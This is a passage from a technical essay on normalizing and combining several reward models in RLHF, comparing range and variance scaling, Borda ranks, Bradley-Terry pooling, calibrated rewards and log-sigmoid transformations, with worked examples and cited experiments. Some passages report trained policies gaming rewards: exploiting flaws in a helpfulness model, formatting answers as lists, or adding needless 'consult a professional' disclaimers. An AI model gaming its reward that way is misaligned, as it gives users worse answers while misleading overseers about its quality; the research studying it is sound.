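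This problem comes from squaring the probabilities, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' broad version doesn't do. It weights the variance within each decision by that decision's probability, so splitting a prompt with probability 1/2 into two with probability 1/4 has no effect, since 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The complaint therefore applies to variance over whole policies but not to the average variance within prompts. Range is the same under both approaches, because the best policy takes the best response to every prompt and the worst policy takes the worst.

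Armstrong also worries that range normalization might encourage extortion because it gives weight to the worst possible outcome, and finds the distance from the mean to the highest score most appealing. This distance compares a random policy with the best one, and an agent with a single goal tries to move from the first to the second. A commenter on the post points out that variance is easier to estimate from samples. The range of a sample depends on its two most extreme members and tends to grow as the developer draws more responses.

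### Exaggerated scores

The rules also differ in how exaggeration affects them. Suppose the builder of one reward model may submit any scores v instead of the accurate scores u, and knows nothing about the other models. The voting-power calculation implies that a small weight on v moves the decision from X to Y with a probability proportional to v(Y) − v(X), and the builder gains u(Y) − u(X) when it does. Averaged over all pairs, the expected gain is proportional to the covariance of u and v.

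If the rule fixes the standard deviation of v, the covariance is largest when v rises in proportion to u, so the builder does best by submitting accurate scores. If the rule fixes the range of v at 1, the covariance is largest when v gives 1 to every response with an above-average score and 0 to every response below average. Strategic voters do the same in range voting, which adds scores between 0 and 1, and so turn it into approval voting, in which people mark the candidates they find acceptable.

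Variance normalization encourages honesty only if the builders don't know each other's scores, or at least all have the same neutral expectations about which options are in contention. In the running example without E, accurate scores make A win, and A's reward 2 score is 1.20. If the builder of reward model 2 knows the reward 1 scores, they can submit −1 for A, 1 for C and 0 for B and D. B then wins, and its true reward 2 score is 1.40. Armstrong notes that every method on the list can give someone a reason to lie in some situation. A method that encourages honesty can also still produce a bad decision. The collapse of range voting into approval voting may be a mild failure, since approval voting works tolerably well in practice.

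A reward model can produce the kind of scores that a strategic voter would submit under range normalization, even though it has no strategy. This happens, for example, when its developers replace a graded safety score with a pass-or-fail verdict. Training can have a similar effect unintentionally, such as when a model learns to give nearly all responses either very high or very low scores.

### Whether a reward model should have equal say

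Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise an objection to equal say, which is that fairness applies to people, not theories. If a theory implies that little is at stake, a method that inflates its stakes misrepresents it. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare, but they point to two other uses for it. It keeps a theory with tiny credence and enormous stakes from deciding everything, and it provides a principled scale if there is no fact about how the theories compare.

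The objection is at least as strong for reward models. Nobody is wronged if a length reward has less influence than a harmlessness reward, and a developer who added the length reward as a minor correction wants it to have less. Equalizing the spreads overrides this intention unless the developer explicitly weights the normalized scores. To choose those weights, the developer would have to decide how much the typical variation in one reward is worth compared with the typical variation in another, and neither the relative utilitarian axioms nor the equal-say arguments can determine that.

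The protection against domination does carry over to rewards. One reward can decide everything merely because its scale happens to be large, as a theory with enormous stakes can, and any of these normalizations prevents that. Equal influence is a starting point for a developer who knows nothing about the rewards' relative importance, but it is harder to defend once the developer has people's overall judgements of responses. Those judgements contain evidence about the exchange rate between the rewards that the spread of the scores does not.

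## Combining rankings instead of scores

Range and variance normalization produced different winners in the running example because the two reward models space their scores differently between the same endpoints. A developer can remove that difference by keeping only each model's ranking. The best-known way to combine rankings is the Borda count, or rank sum, which Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the 18th century. It gives a response one point for every response that a model ranks below it.

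| Response | Points from reward 1 | Points from reward 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B wins because it comes second under both rewards, while A and C each come first under one and fourth under the other.

When a model ranks m responses without ties, its points are 0, 1, …, m − 1. Every model's points therefore have the same range, m − 1, and the same variance, (m² − 1)/12. With five responses, the range is 4 and the variance is 2. Dividing points by their range or standard deviation thus uses the same divisor for every model. Once scores become ranks, range normalization, variance normalization and Borda all produce the same combined ranking.

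This equality no longer holds when responses tie. Suppose a pass-or-fail check fails one response out of eight, and tied responses share the points for the places they occupy. The seven passing responses get 4 points each and the failing one gets 0, so the variance is 1.75, compared with 5.25 for a model that ranks all eight strictly. The check has less influence than a graded score, and the choice between range and variance matters again.

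A rank sum stays the same under any increasing transformation of the scores, but it depends on which other responses are being compared. B scores higher than D on both rewards, so nobody would choose D while B is available. Yet removing D lowers B's rank sum by two points and A's and C's by one each, which leaves all three tied on 4.

With more models, adding a response that few of them would choose can change which response wins the Borda count. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) give an example with five voters, who could equally be five reward models. Three rank blue first, red second and green third, and two rank red first, green second and blue third. Red wins the Borda count with 7 points against 6 for blue and 2 for green, although a majority ranks blue first. Without green, blue wins by three votes to two.

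They recommend maximal lotteries instead, also called von Neumann winners, which no other lottery beats on average. In this example, blue would get all the probability. But majorities are of little use to a developer with two reward models, because every disagreement is a one-to-one tie. In the running example, any mixture of A, B and C is a maximal lottery. Borda can separate A, B and C only because it also counts how they compare with D and E.

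### Pooled comparisons produce a Borda ranking

Developers sometimes put all their comparisons into one dataset and train a single reward model, instead of training two and combining them. In doing so, they may be using something close to Borda without intending to. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, contains one set of comparisons about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to pooled data ranks responses by their average win rate, the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. If each annotator has a fixed ranking, this is the same order as the Borda count gives.

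Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z. Training raises or lowers r(y) until the predicted choices match the observed ones as closely as possible, and at that point the derivative of the fit with respect to r(y) is zero. This gives

average over z of P(y, z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

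The left side is y's win rate. The right side is the same function of r(y) for every response, and it increases with r(y) because σ does, so a response with a higher win rate has a higher fitted score. The equation appears in Ernst Zermelo's work, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently.

The result needs four conditions:

- The alternatives in the comparisons come from the same distribution for every response.
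- There are enough comparisons for observed frequencies to match those in the population.
- The reward model can give each response any score, whatever scores it gives the others.
- A best fit with finite scores exists. A small penalty on squared scores guarantees this and keeps the order the same, since it only adds a multiple of r(y) to the right side of the equation.

The win rates in this theorem depend on how consistently annotators choose, so the pooled reward, unlike the rank sum, depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose half the annotators judge by reward 1 and half by reward 2. If they never make mistakes, B wins 75% of its comparisons and A and C win 62.5% each, so the fitted reward puts B first. If they instead choose with the Bradley-Terry probabilities given by the scores, A wins 62% and B 60%, so A comes first. Doubling reward 2's scores, which is equivalent to making the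 second group more consistent, puts B back ahead by a tenth of a percentage point. To get a true rank sum, the developer has to train separate models and rank the responses under each.

The third condition can fail badly. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) construct a case for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. Every annotator prefers one response to another, but the fitted reward ranks them in the opposite order. The preferred response has slightly less of a feature that most annotators value in the other comparisons, and slightly more of a second feature. Because the same weights have to fit all the comparisons, the first feature gets too much weight for this pair. A Borda count can't reverse a unanimous preference.

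Developers usually train a reward model's features as well as its weights, so a linear reward is a simplified case. But more flexible rewards do not necessarily solve the problem. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that later work showed that the failure also occurs with polynomial rewards of limited degree. The paper's own method penalizes a linear reward for contradicting unanimous or majority preferences. On a dataset that records each annotator's choices separately, it produced 16% fewer contradictions than ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting.

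Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under Borda. Ranks prevent people from exaggerating the size of a gap, but not from changing the order. For example, the builder of reward model 1 could submit the ranking A, E, D, B, C, which places E, a response with no chance of winning, above A's serious rivals. A would then win with 5 points, against 4 each for B, C and D.

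### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often write the same answer in several wordings, which can change a Borda result. In the running example, adding two near-copies of A, each slightly worse than A on both rewards, gives A four more points because A beats both copies under both rewards. B and C beat the copies only under reward 2, so they gain two points each. A now wins with 9 points, against 8 for B and 7 for C.

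Voting theorists call such copies clones. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define a version of clone independence for reward learning in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*: the effect of adding a response on the learned rewards should shrink to zero as that response gets closer to an existing one. They prove that standard Bradley-Terry training with a penalty on squared scores fails this test. The fitted order follows win rates, and adding copies of one response changes what every other response is compared against.

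Procaccia and colleagues also test the effect of near-duplicates on the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote descriptions focusing on food, art or romance, and simulated three types of annotator who cared about these topics to different degrees. A reward model trained on the original dataset gave romance the highest average score, but when they added near-duplicates, art scored highest. They built the example to show the effect, and say it doesn't establish how often clones cause problems in practice.

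Their remedy is to weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Suppose three responses sit at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the third is added at (0.9, 1), it shares that corner's weight, and the other two weights fall only to 0.34 and 0.24. Training with these weights is provably robust to near-duplicates, and in the Paris test the average scores for the three topics hardly moved. But the developer must choose how to represent responses as points and measure distance between them, which Halpern and colleagues describe as shifting the burden from finding duplicates to defining closeness.

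The guarantee also assumes that annotators' choice probabilities change gradually between similar responses, so that near-copies split the votes about evenly. A reward model's strict rankings violate this assumption. If A and its two copies are each weighted one third, A still beats B by 6.33 to 6, because each model gives A a full win over copies that are almost as good. B wins only if the developer also treats near-copies as tied, which lowers A's total to 5.67.

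### Ranking against a reference policy

Ranks within a small group of samples are coarse, and they shift with every new group. A developer can avoid this by ranking each response against a large fixed sample from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The score becomes

C(x, y) = share of reference responses to prompt x that score lower than y, counting ties as half.

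This is a Borda count in which each response is compared with responses sampled from the reference policy. Its score no longer depends on the other responses just sampled from the policy being trained.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, call this share of wins the calibrated reward and prove that it stays the same under every strictly increasing transformation m of the reward r. Since m(r(y)) exceeds m(r(z)) exactly when r(y) exceeds r(z), y beats the same reference responses as before. They also show that, if ties are negligible, the calibrated rewards of the reference policy's responses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Two reward models calibrated this way therefore have the same range and variance over those responses on every prompt.

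The developer estimates C from K reference samples per prompt. *InfAlign* bounds the largest error over all responses by √(log(2/δ) / 2K), with probability at least 1 − δ. For the 100 samples used in the experiments, the bound is 0.14 with 95% confidence. With eight samples it would be 0.48, which guarantees almost nothing. Another limitation is that a response better than all K samples scores exactly 1, however much better it is, and using more samples doesn't remove this limitation. As training improves the policy, more of its responses score 1.

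Balashankar and colleagues trained separate models for helpfulness, harmlessness and summarization, and used a larger reward model to judge them. For the same divergence from the starting model, calibrated rewards gave higher win rates than the other methods on the first two tasks and similar ones on the third. They then transformed the calibrated reward u to suit how people would use the model. For best-of-4 selection, they trained on e^(10u), which widens the differences between high rewards. This raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarization over the best competing method. These experiments support using rankings to train on one reward, but none of them combined several rewards.

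Ranks can also simplify the training itself. Computing the optimal policy under a KL penalty exactly requires its normalizing constant Z(x), which is the average of e^(r/β) over the base policy's responses. Rare responses with very high rewards dominate that average. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Quantile rewards, which are again the share of reference responses that a response matches or beats, spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average then has an exact value:

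Z = ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

Because Z is known, the QRPO method can train on one scored response at a time. It adjusts the policy until β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) equals the response's quantile minus β · log Z. The formula also caps the effect of any single response. At β = 0.1, the top response becomes about ten times as likely as before, whatever its raw score.

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with other methods, including DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and SimPO, a variant that adjusts for length. They trained 225 models with each method. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, QRPO's best Llama 8B models from two training datasets had length-controlled win rates of 50.6% and 49.8%. SimPO's had 49.2% and 47.0%, and DPO's had 47.7% and 39.4%. Results with Mistral 7B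 were mixed, and DPO had higher win rates without length control for both datasets. On LeetCode programming problems, models trained with QRPO passed 32.7% of test cases on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO.

These gains don't show that ranks are better than raw scores, since the methods also differ in whether they learn from pairs or single responses. The gains also didn't require precise ranks. On the first of the two chat datasets, QRPO used one reference sample per prompt, so each "quantile" recorded only whether the response scored at least as high as that sample.

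The exact formula for Z no longer applies when a developer adds two quantile rewards, because the distribution of the sum depends on how closely the two models agree. If they rank responses identically, the sums spread evenly from 0 to 2, and if they rank them in exactly opposite order, every response gets a sum of 1. The developer can fix this by ranking each sum against the sums for the reference samples. This restores an even spread from 0 to 1 without reordering the responses, as long as the sums have few ties.

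### How many points each rank is worth

GRPO computes advantages within a group of samples, and Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR*, replace its z-scores with a function of rank. For a group of N responses,

advantage of response i = Φ⁻¹((rank of i − ½) / N),

where the lowest reward has rank 1 and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the standard normal distribution into the value below which that share lies. In a group of eight without ties, the advantages are always ±0.16, ±0.49, ±0.89 and ±1.53. An ordinary z-score can reach √(N − 1), or 2.65 for eight responses, when one response stands out and the rest tie.

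The full method, TACE, also changes how much each word of a response contributes to the update. Chen and colleagues used it to train an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, which they tested on five benchmarks of reasoning about images.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | TACE | TACE with z-scores instead of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 62.44 | 65.11 | 68.67 | 64.17 |
| MathVista | 73.80 | 76.20 | 80.60 | 76.20 |
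| MathVision | 47.37 | 48.82 | 56.58 | 50.53 |
| ZeroBench | 19.76 | 22.60 | 18.86 | – |
| WeMath | 54.10 | 56.57 | 45.62 | – |

Based on the last column, the rank step seems to account for much of the gain on the first three benchmarks. TACE did worse than the untrained model on the other two, and the cause is unknown because Chen and colleagues did not run the z-score version on them. When they kept the ranks but dropped the change to word-level credit, the model scored 65.31, 77.58 and 52.76 on the first three benchmarks, closer to GRPO's scores.

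If the reward is only pass or fail, ranks add no protection against outliers and only change the size of the update. One success in eight attempts gets an advantage of 1.53 instead of 2.65, and four successes get 0.77 each instead of 1. TACE therefore shrinks updates most when successes or failures are rare, which could matter on hard problems.

Chen and colleagues use a single reward and leave several rewards to future work. Extending the method to a sum would require choosing how far apart to space the ranks, which the ranks alone don't determine. Borda gives equal steps between neighbouring ranks, while normal quantiles give larger steps at both ends. B wins the running example either way. Without D, Borda produces a three-way tie, while normal quantiles put A and C ahead with 0.83 each, against 0.64 for B. Plurality, which gives one point to each model's top-ranked response and nothing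 to the rest, never gives B a point. If a developer applied the e^(10u) transformation from *InfAlign* to each reward before adding, with the five responses as the reference sample, A and C would score about 8,100 each and B about 2,200.

All these rules pass the order test and give every model the same range and variance when there are no ties. They differ in whether they favor a response that is excellent on one reward or one that is good on several. Discarding the scores removes the reward models' arbitrary units, but the developer still has to decide how much each rank is worth.

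### Ranking whole policies

Borda can also rank policies instead of responses, by ordering them by average reward under each reward model and adding the ranks. There are far too many policies to list, so Alamdari and colleagues measure volume instead of counting policies. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The achievable lists of frequencies form a polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces, and a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of its frequencies. The policies that a given policy beats under one reward model therefore fill the part of the polytope on one side of a flat cut. The policy's rank under that model is that part's share of the total volume, and its Borda score is the sum of these shares over all the models.

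The earlier example with two equally common prompts shows how this differs from ranking responses. Y scores 1 higher than Z on helpfulness for each prompt, while Z scores higher on harmlessness, by 6 on the dangerous prompt and by 0.02 on the innocuous one. If we rank the responses separately for each prompt, Y and Z tie on both, as they did under narrow normalization.

A policy here consists of two probabilities, one for choosing Z on each prompt, so the set of all policies is a square. Choosing Z on the dangerous prompt and Y on the innocuous one is more harmless than 99.8% of the policies in the square and more helpful than 50% of them. Its total is 1.50, and no policy scores higher. Always choosing Y and always choosing Z each total 1.00.

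The difference in stakes matters because a policy's average reward adds up gaps across prompts before the policies are ranked. Adding a constant to one model's scores for a prompt shifts every policy's average equally, and changing the model's unit rescales all the averages, so neither changes the ranks. An increasing transformation that shrank the gap of 6 to the size of the gap of 0.02 would change the ranks. Ranking whole policies passes the unit test, provided each model's unit is the same on every prompt, but fails the order test.

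Finding the policy with the highest Borda score is computationally hard in general. Alamdari and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming, a method for optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. They also adapt a fairness rule that maximizes the smallest share any party gets. This rule is easier to compute and did especially well in their experiments.

Another difficulty is that, for language models, the volume shares would hardly distinguish a policy slightly better than average from an excellent one. A randomly chosen policy's good and bad choices cancel out over thousands of prompts, so average reward varies very little between such policies. A policy only slightly better than average would therefore beat nearly all others under every reward.

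### When the size of a gap matters

Under reward 2, D beats A by 0.08 and C beats B by 2.60, but Borda counts each gap as one point. If reward 2 measures safety, the first gap might come from a slightly clumsy warning and the second from the difference between safe and dangerous advice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose seeing this information lowers utility by 0.1 for 80% of users and raises it by 1 for the other 20%. Including it raises average utility by 0.12, but four in five users prefer the response without it, so a reward model fitted to the pooled choices scores the response with it lower.

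Halpern and colleagues bound how far the Borda winner's average reward can fall below the best response's. They assume that every annotator's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they use η for the annotators' consistency, which multiplies the gap between rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula. In the worst case, the ratio of the best response's average reward to the Borda winner's grows at least linearly and at most quadratically with η. No method that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee a ratio much below η/2. The guarantees weaken as annotators become more consistent because near-certain choices reveal only which response is better, while less certain choices also give information about the size of the gap.

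The argument for ranks is that reward models measure gaps poorly. The unit of their scores depends on how consistent the annotators were, and a flaw in a model can produce an extreme score. The sixth response, which scores 8 on reward 1 and 0 on reward 2, changed the winner under range normalization. Under Borda it gets only 5.5 points, and B still wins with 7. Balashankar and colleagues found another reason to be cautious about gaps when they plotted scores against ranks for 100 responses to each of ten prompts. The same score gap could span many ranks on one prompt and few on another. They call this miscalibration, but the plot can't show whether the scores or the ranks misrepresent quality, since quality may really be more unevenly spread on some prompts.

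Developers can test whether the gaps between scores are noise. They can retrain the reward model on a fresh sample of comparisons and see whether the same pairs of responses have large gaps, after allowing for a change of unit. They can also take pairs that are equally far apart in rank but have different gaps, and ask new annotators to compare them. If annotators agree no more often on the pairs with large gaps, the gaps add no information to the ranks.

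Passing these tests would not show that a large gap is important. If 98% of annotators prefer the version of an answer without a spelling mistake, the Bradley-Terry gap is about 4 logits, although little is at stake. To find out whether larger gaps mean higher stakes, developers need ratings of severity, or overall judgements of responses on which the reward models disagree. If people side with the harmlessness model more often when its gap is larger, even though the distance in rank is the same, then ranks discard something people care about. Halpern and colleagues list other sources of such evidence, including how long annotators take to decide and multiple comparisons from each annotator.

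## Converting rewards to the probability of beating a reference response

Range normalization, variance normalization and ranks all give every reward a similar spread over a set of responses. Wang and colleagues give the rewards a shared meaning instead. They convert each score into the probability that annotators would prefer the response to a reference response, then train on the logarithm of that probability:

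u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

Here r_ref(x) is the reward model's score for the reference response to prompt x. They call this the log-sigmoid-centered (LSC) transformation.

### Deriving the formula

The derivation starts from a goal for training. Call a response good if an annotator prefers it to the reference. Now imagine that the base policy writes many responses, an annotator compares each with the reference, and we keep only the good ones. By Bayes' rule, the responses we keep follow the distribution

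π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · P(good | x, y).

Wang and colleagues want the trained policy to have this distribution. Training on a reward u with a KL penalty of strength β gives π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/β). At β = 1, this matches the target distribution if u is log P(good | x, y). Other values of β raise P(good | x, y) to the power 1/β. At β = ½, for example, a response has to satisfy two independent annotators instead of one.

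Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that annotators prefer a response with reward r to a reference with reward r_ref is σ(r − r_ref). Subtracting r_ref also removes the undetermined constant C(x).

The transformation makes a large difference when responses are much better than the reference. Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. Their odds of beating it are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, so training on the raw reward at β = 1 multiplies the model's probability of producing the second response, relative to the first, by about 10. Training on the transformed reward multiplies this relative probability by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that people would see little difference between two such responses, and that a learned reward model probably can't tell them apart reliably.

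If a response beats the reference with probability p, a small increase in its raw reward raises u by 1 − p times that increase. So u rises almost as fast as the raw reward when the response is far below the reference, half as fast when the two score equally, and a tenth as fast when the response wins 90% of the time.

### Several goals as a logical AND

With several goals, Wang and colleagues want responses that are good on all of them. If the judgements on different goals are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability of being good on every goal is the product of the separate probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum:

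u(x, y) = log σ(r₁(x, y) − r₁,ref(x)) + … + log σ(rₙ(x, y) − rₙ,ref(x)).

In the paper's example, one response has a 0.9 probability of beating the reference on each of two goals. Another has a probability of 0.45 on the first goal and 0.99 on the second. The product of the odds is 81 for both responses (9 × 9 and 9/11 × 99), so training on the raw sum leaves their relative probability unchanged. The probability of beating the reference on both goals is 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.4455 for the lopsided one, so training on the transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8.

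The independence assumption allows a response's helpfulness and harmlessness to be related. It only requires that, for a given prompt and response, knowing an annotator's verdict on one goal doesn't help predict the verdict on the other. Some such assumption is necessary because separate reward models don't show how often the verdicts coincide. Without it, the probability of being good on both goals can be anywhere from p₁ + p₂ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of p₁ and p₂. The balanced response above ranks higher throughout these ranges, with 80–90% against 44–45%. But if one response has probabilities of 0.7 and 0.7 and another has 0.5 and 0.95, the ranges are 40–70% and 45–50%, so their ranking depends on the assumption.

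Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the outcomes are independent, which is least plausible for a reward ensemble. If five models predict the same verdict and each gives a probability of 0.9, the chance that the response is good is still 0.9, but their product is 0.59.

### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using half of each dataset to train reward models and half to train the policy. The reward models were two copies of T5-base (220 million parameters), and the policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google language model. Wang and colleagues trained the policy with PPO at several strengths of the KL penalty.

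They first trained on one goal at a time. For harmlessness, the reference was a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the base policy and trained two predictors, one for the mean of the scores and one for their standard deviation. They used these predictions to estimate the 85th percentile, assuming a normal distribution, and took that as the reference score. At every distance from the base policy, the transformed reward produced higher win rates than the raw reward, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. It also reduced two shortcuts that the raw rewards encouraged: formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a therapist, doctor or other professional.

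An ablation on helpfulness tested the two parts of the transformation separately. Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because subtracting a constant for each prompt doesn't change the optimal policy. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than the raw reward. This version treats zero as the reference score on every prompt, but a score of zero doesn't mean the same quality on every prompt. If a prompt's constant is +10, almost every response gets a probability near 1 and the policy learns almost nothing from that prompt. If it is −10, the log-sigmoid is nearly a straight line and has almost no effect.

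To combine helpfulness and harmlessness, Wang and colleagues compared the sum of transformed rewards with weighted sums of raw rewards, trying weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reporting the best. A response counted as a success if the larger reward model scored it above the base policy's median on both goals. The transformed sum had more successes both in PPO training and in best-of-k selection, with k up to 191. It also did better close to the base policy, where there is little reward hacking (raising the score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes), so they credit most of that gain to the logical AND. Further from the base policy, results with the raw sum got worse. The policy trained on it reached very high harmlessness scores, then exploited flaws in the helpfulness model to keep its helpfulness score high too.

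The test favoured the method because success meant beating a median on both goals, and in the best-of-k experiments those medians were also the references. The transformed sum therefore rewarded almost exactly what the test measured. The larger reward model was also trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors. The method did better than adding raw rewards, but the experiments did not compare it with z-scores, range scores or ranks.

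### The reference takes over from the weights

Wang and colleagues add the transformed rewards without weights because they see no clear interpretation for weights in this sum. They point out that changing the references has an effect similar to weighting. Lowering the reference for one reward makes that reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on the others.

They chose each goal's reference based on its weight in the best raw sum of rewards. In best-of-k selection, the weights were equal, so they used the median as the reference for both goals. In PPO training, helpfulness had a weight of 0.6, so they raised its reference to the 75th percentile.

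In the running example, changing the references is enough to make any of A, B and C win. The table shows each response's probability of beating the reference on both rewards, assuming independence. D is the median response under both rewards, and E is the worst. (D itself can't win because B scores higher on both.)

| Reference for reward 1 | Reference for reward 2 | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
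| E | E | 75% | 78% | 63% | B |
| D | D | 31% | 29% | 5% | A |
| E | D | 47% | 52% | 61% | C |

In the last row, a response only has to beat E to score well on reward 1. A, B and C all have a good chance of doing that, so reward 2 determines the choice.

A reference response is still easier to discuss than a weight such as 0.6, because people can read it. For example, a developer can ask whether answers should be at least as safe as a refusal, and others can read the refusal and disagree. But the probabilities don't determine how much each goal should count.

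### The unit still matters

The formula also assumes that scores are in logits. With D as the reference for both rewards, A wins with 31.0% to B's 29.1%. If all of reward 2's scores double, including the reference's, B wins with 30.8% to A's 29.7%. A falls because it scores slightly below D on reward 2, and doubling the scores doubles that gap.

Rescaling reward 2 has a more limited effect here than with a raw sum, where doubling it put C first. With D as the reference, no rescaling of reward 2 can make C win, because C's chance of beating D on reward 1 is only 6%. Multiplying reward 2 by a very large number turns it into a pass-or-fail test against D that B passes and A fails. Multiplying it by a number close to zero makes every probability on reward 2 about 50%, so reward 2 no longer affects the choice.

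Developers can check whether scores are in logits by comparing the predicted probabilities with annotators' choices on new pairs. If the unit is wrong, they can correct it by dividing score differences by a temperature T, so that p = σ(difference/T). *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fits a separate temperature for each of its reward scorers on 11,026 pairs and evaluates the probabilities on 11,535 others. If someone doubles a model's scores, the fitted T also doubles and the probabilities stay the same. For Bradley-Terry rewards, the log-sigmoid sum therefore passes the unit test if the developer recalibrates each model first.

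Even a calibrated win probability depends on both how much better the response is and how consistently annotators judge such comparisons, so 90% on harmlessness doesn't necessarily mean a larger improvement than 70% on helpfulness.

A temperature fitted on ordinary responses may also become inaccurate during training. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared a reward model's predicted win probabilities with a separate language model's judgments as training progressed. The two agreed well at first, but less well once the predicted probability exceeded about 0.8. The log-sigmoid limits the harm, because above that level it passes on less than a fifth of any further increase in the score.

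### Utility curves from economics

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, have a similar aim but start from economics. Economists usually assume that each extra unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the one before. The Inada conditions add two extremes: for someone with unlimited bread, another piece adds nothing, and for someone with none, the first crumb is worth an enormous amount. The Inada Reward Transformation applies the same idea to rewards:

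- at or below a threshold τ, the new reward is b · (r − τ), where b sets the penalty for low scores;
- above τ, it is log(r − τ + 1).

The logarithm is the γ = 1 case of a family of curves in which γ = 0 gives the straight line r − τ. Above the threshold, the logarithm flattens much more slowly than the log-sigmoid. Four points above the threshold or reference, one more point adds about 0.2 under the logarithm and about 0.01 under the log-sigmoid. Below the threshold, the curve has constant slope b, so it doesn't reproduce the second extreme.

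The transformation depends on both the zero and the unit of the rewards. The threshold is the same for every prompt, so a prompt's arbitrary constant can move all its responses above or below it. The 1 inside the logarithm is in reward units, so rescaling a reward can change the ranking. If we transform both rewards in the running example with τ = 0, B narrowly beats A, 2.402 to 2.398. Doubling reward 1 puts A ahead, and so does adding 1 to every reward 2 score. Above the threshold, adding the logarithms ranks responses by the product of (r − τ + 1) across rewards. This is the product rule of Zhong and colleagues with 1 − τ added to each reward, so the two rules share this weakness.

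Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, on the same Anthropic data. They transformed only the harmlessness reward and added the raw helpfulness reward. After trying 24 settings, they chose γ = 1, b = 2 and τ = 0. A larger Gemma model then compared the resulting policy with one trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. Excluding ties, the policy trained with the transformed reward won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons. Ties made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons. The policy trained on the plain sum had learned odd behaviors, such as ending an answer about hot dog toppings with a smiley and a statement that it wasn't a doctor.

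The full results make it doubtful that the curve caused the improvement. The table gives win rates on the test data against the same plain-sum policy, excluding ties. In the first three rows, γ = 1 and b = 2.

| Harmlessness reward | Helpfulness reward | Wins on harmlessness | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve with τ = −1 | Unchanged | 50% | 66% |
| Curve with τ = 0 (chosen) | Unchanged | 75% | 52% |
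| Curve with τ = 5 | Unchanged | 60% | 9% |
| 1 added to every score | Unchanged | 47% | 67% |
| Unchanged | 3 added to every score | 75% | 52% |

The last two rows use γ = 0 and b = 1, which reduces the formula to r − τ. This only adds a constant to the reward, so the optimal policy doesn't change. Yet adding 3 to every helpfulness score gave the same win rates as the chosen curve. A constant can affect training because the algorithm has to learn to predict the typical reward, but this effect is unrelated to diminishing returns. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report standard errors of about one percentage point for average preferences, but these don't seem to include this variation between training runs.

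Some of the variation with the threshold τ makes sense. If nearly all harmlessness scores are below 5, setting τ = 5 with b = 2 doubles the weight on harmlessness, which could explain why helpfulness suffered. But lowering b to 1 in the chosen setting reduced the helpfulness win rate to 7%, even though a lower b puts less weight on harmlessness. Maura-Rivero and colleagues attribute that drop to evasive answers and acknowledge that better ways to choose the threshold are needed. Several training runs for each setting would show how much of the difference between thresholds is due to chance.

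### Later tests of the log-sigmoid

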